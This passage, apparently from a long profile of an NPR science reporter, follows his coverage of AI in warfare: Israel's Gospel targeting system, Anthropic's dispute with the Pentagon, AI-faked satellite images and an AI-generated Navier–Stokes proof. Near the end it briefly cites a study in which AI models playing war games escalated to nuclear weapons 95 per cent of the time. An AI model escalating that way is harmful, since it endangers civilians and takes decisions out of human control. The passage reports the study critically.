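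The military said in a post on 2 November that the Gospel allowed precise attacks on Hamas infrastructure with "minimal harm to those not involved". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, asked how that could be true given the devastation. The Gaza health ministry had counted more than 18,000 dead, most of them women and children, and independent researchers estimated that about one in three buildings was damaged or destroyed. These figures are hard to reconcile with minimal harm, but they don't show that the software was misidentifying targets. An army can correctly locate a Hamas commander and still kill dozens of civilians if its officers accept those deaths.

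Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the targets would be unreliable. Khlaaf argued that AI systems draw statistical inferences from old data and often make mistakes, and that automating targets imprecisely is "not far from indiscriminate targeting". Khlaaf was inferring this from AI's record in other fields, and nobody Brumfiel quoted, including the military, gave an error rate for the Gospel.

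The critics' worry about the analyst is more specific and more important, because the analyst is the main safeguard. Suchman said that a large number of recommendations leaves people less room for judgment. Mimran, who was far from hostile to the system, similarly said that analysts under pressure will tend to accept its suggestions, whether or not they are correct. If a strike then goes wrong, Khlaaf said, it is unclear whether to blame the analyst, the programmers or the officers who gathered the data.

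The most serious accusation came from two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. They reported that the military was using the system to manufacture targets so that it could keep bombing at an enormous rate and punish the population. Brumfiel told readers that NPR had not independently verified this. The rise in strikes is consistent with the accusation, but strikes would also have risen if the military had simply decided to fight a much larger war.

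Brumfiel ended the article by looking at other countries. Robert Ashley, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that American analysts and commanders also make the final decisions about strikes. He added that Russia and China are working on similar systems, though he gave no evidence for this in the article. Anthony King, a professor of defence studies at Exeter, saw targeting software as a step towards robotic weapons that can find and kill people with little human involvement. Two years later, Brumfiel reported on whether companies should let their AI power such weapons.

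### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Brumfiel and Shannon Bond, an NPR correspondent who covers false and misleading claims, reported the decision in *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026), which NHPR, NPR's New Hampshire member station, republished. Bobby Allyn contributed to the story.

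Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, but it refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It said that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. Only the objection to weapons could disappear as models improve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, blurred this distinction by calling both uses "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

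The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using AI in either way. Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both. But the Pentagon insisted that companies let it use their models "for all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

If the Pentagon never planned to do these things, the restrictions would seem to make no difference to it, and Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, they had not affected a single mission. The disagreement was over who decides, because a company that writes limits into a contract also gets a say in what counts as surveillance or an autonomous weapon, even if the law already contains similar limits.

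Jerry McGinn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, partly supported the Pentagon. McGinn said contractors don't usually tell the department how to use their products, because it would then have to negotiate every use in every contract, but added that AI is new and largely untested, which might justify an exception. Bond and Brumfiel introduced this passage with "Independent experts say", although McGinn is the only one they quoted.

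The department had set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. that Friday. It had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to provide its tools. It had also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company's products from defence contracts. The two threats are in tension, since the first implies that the military needs Claude and the second implies that Claude is a danger. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced that he was applying the label.

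Hegseth and Anthropic disagreed about how far the designation reached. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that federal law gave him no such power, and that the designation could cover only the use of Claude in defence contracts. The scope could matter more to Anthropic than the lost contract, because many of its other customers may also sell to the military. The contract was worth at most about 1.4 per cent of its $14 billion in revenue.

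Hours later OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, announced a deal to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. That morning its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sided with Anthropic on the two "red lines" and said the Pentagon should not be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*. Altman said the new agreement contained the same kind of safeguards.

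Bond and Brumfiel sensibly reported this as Altman's account, since his wording leaves room for doubt. He described a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance, but for weapons he described "human responsibility for the use of force". The night before, he had told staff in a note that he wanted to exclude autonomous weapons that act without human approval. A commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot. Altman also said the Pentagon already "reflects" these principles in law and policy, so the Pentagon may have conceded little beyond what it was already telling Anthropic.

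Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court, and Trump gave agencies six months to phase out the company's products. On 12 March, Science Friday's *How Is AI Being Used In The Iran War?* (2026) introduced a discussion of military AI by describing Anthropic as "out" at the Pentagon and OpenAI as "in".

### Fake video and fake satellite images

AI also affects the evidence Brumfiel uses in his war reporting. People can now make realistic video with AI, which makes public footage harder to trust.

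Many of the misleading posts he had described from the first weeks of the Ukraine war were real footage with false captions, which a reporter could expose by finding the original. A generated clip has no original, and it may also pass the usual check of its background against a map. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS wrote in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* (OSINT means open-source intelligence) that AI-generated content can now mimic authentic scenes and locations. If a generator can copy a street convincingly, matching a clip to a map no longer shows that anyone filmed there.

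Reporters therefore have to give more weight to where a video came from and whether independent evidence supports it. The Zaporizhzhia plant's own livestream of the Russian attack would be fairly credible by this standard, since later photographs supported it, while a ten-second clip from an anonymous account would have little credibility.

Jake Godin, a senior researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, called satellite images "kind of a safe bet" for cross-checking because they are hard to fake and usually come from a known company or institution. On 30 July 2026, Google added a feature to Google Earth that let anyone zoom in on a place, type a description and get an AI-generated picture of it. Google withdrew the feature a day later, as Brumfiel reported in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

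NPR could test the product itself for this story, and easily made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of floodwater around the US Capitol, neither of which had happened. Henk van Ess, the open-source researcher who first wrote about the danger, had asked the tool for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and it refused none of these requests.

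Google had said it prevented images on harmful topics, but these tests are good evidence that it mostly didn't. Its other defence was SynthID, a hidden watermark that lets Google's own tools recognise the pictures as AI-generated. The watermark would help a careful journalist, but not someone who sees a picture of a burning oil terminal on social media and shares it without checking. When Google withdrew the feature, it said some users had shared images that appeared to break its rules and that it was working on stronger safeguards. It also said professionals had found the tool useful.

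People could already make such fakes with more effort. Early in the war between Iran and the US and Israel, Iranian media carried fake pictures of a wrecked American base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google Earth images and Google's AI. Real satellite images later showed that the base was damaged, but in a different way, so a reporter who exposed the fake and concluded that the base was untouched would also have been wrong. Godin expected the one-click version to multiply the fakes, and thought governments would find it easier to dismiss genuine images as AI. Such dismissals could hurt reporting like Brumfiel's even if he never falls for a fake, because it depends on readers believing the real pictures.

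### A proof that people struggled to read

In September 2026 Brumfiel returned to physics and mathematics to report on work done by AI. OpenAI had announced on 8 September that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Engineers use the equations every day, but mathematicians had not known whether their solutions can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000.

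Two weeks later, Brumfiel's NPR story *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians had learned little from the solution. They believed the proof was correct, but the 166 dense pages the AI had drafted did not separate the important steps from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract "any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

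The headline is harsher than the article, in which Brumfiel wrote that humanity had learned "very little". Even that is debatable, since people learned the answer to a question they had been unable to answer for decades, though they did not get an explanation they could use elsewhere.

He also reconstructed the race behind the announcement. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been nearing a solution with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI said that on 1 September it heard rumours that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved, and then set its model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 AI agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes and generated about 130 billion tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Brumfiel estimated the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on what OpenAI charges for its most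 advanced public model. The estimate gives a useful sense of scale, but OpenAI used an internal model, and the price it charges customers isn't its own cost.

Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI must have known more about the pair's approach than it admitted. He had also said publicly that the company offered to credit him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. OpenAI denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. Buckmaster called the evidence circumstantial, and as a competitor he was not a neutral judge of the paper, which he called "terribly written". He conceded that his own rushed results were not well written either.

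Maynard had hoped the episode would show what people and AI could do together, but complained that it became a "scrappy, messy battle". He had signed a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a prestigious mathematics prize, about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group to help review and share new results, but said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue them.

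### AI across his beat, and the question of catastrophe

As of late November 2026, five of the ten latest stories on NPR's page for Brumfiel involved AI. Two were the Google Earth and Navier–Stokes stories. The other three covered political candidates who use AI to flatter themselves and attack opponents, a legal fight over a cartoon stick that could help decide who owns AI-generated characters, and a fridge-sized satellite carrying AI chips, part of an effort to put data centres in orbit. In a sixth story, he returned to nuclear power, reporting that the reactor company Valar Atomics wants to place more than 450 reactors on over 9,500 acres of Utah to supply a huge data centre project.

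NPR also has a team that covers AI, and broadcast a segment about the team on 10 October 2026, *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story* (Sánchez, Rose and colleagues, 2026). Brumfiel is not in the credits, but they list the people who made the segment, so they don't show whether he belongs to the team.

Some of NPR's most direct coverage of catastrophic risk from AI is by his colleagues. In September, Kaste (2025) reported on researchers who fear that an AI smarter than people could wipe out humanity, including Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview with the NPR host Steve Inskeep, which WYSU (2026) carried on 30 March, Tristan Harris cited a university study in which leading AI models played war games and escalated to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Harris took this as a sign that people don't control what AI will do. The result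 is alarming, but it is weak evidence about a real crisis, where people would decide how much authority to give a model.

Brumfiel's own comments on AI are narrower. In the Navier–Stokes story, he wrote that AI "appears to be rapidly gaining mathematical insights" and that the hurried results "seem muddled". In the Gospel article, he called the pace of Israel's bombing "astonishing" and its toll on civilians "enormous", but left judgments of the software to the people he interviewed. He and Bond did not say whether Anthropic or the Pentagon was right. In the Google Earth story, he used "horrifying" to describe how the feature looked to analysts who rely on the company's images.
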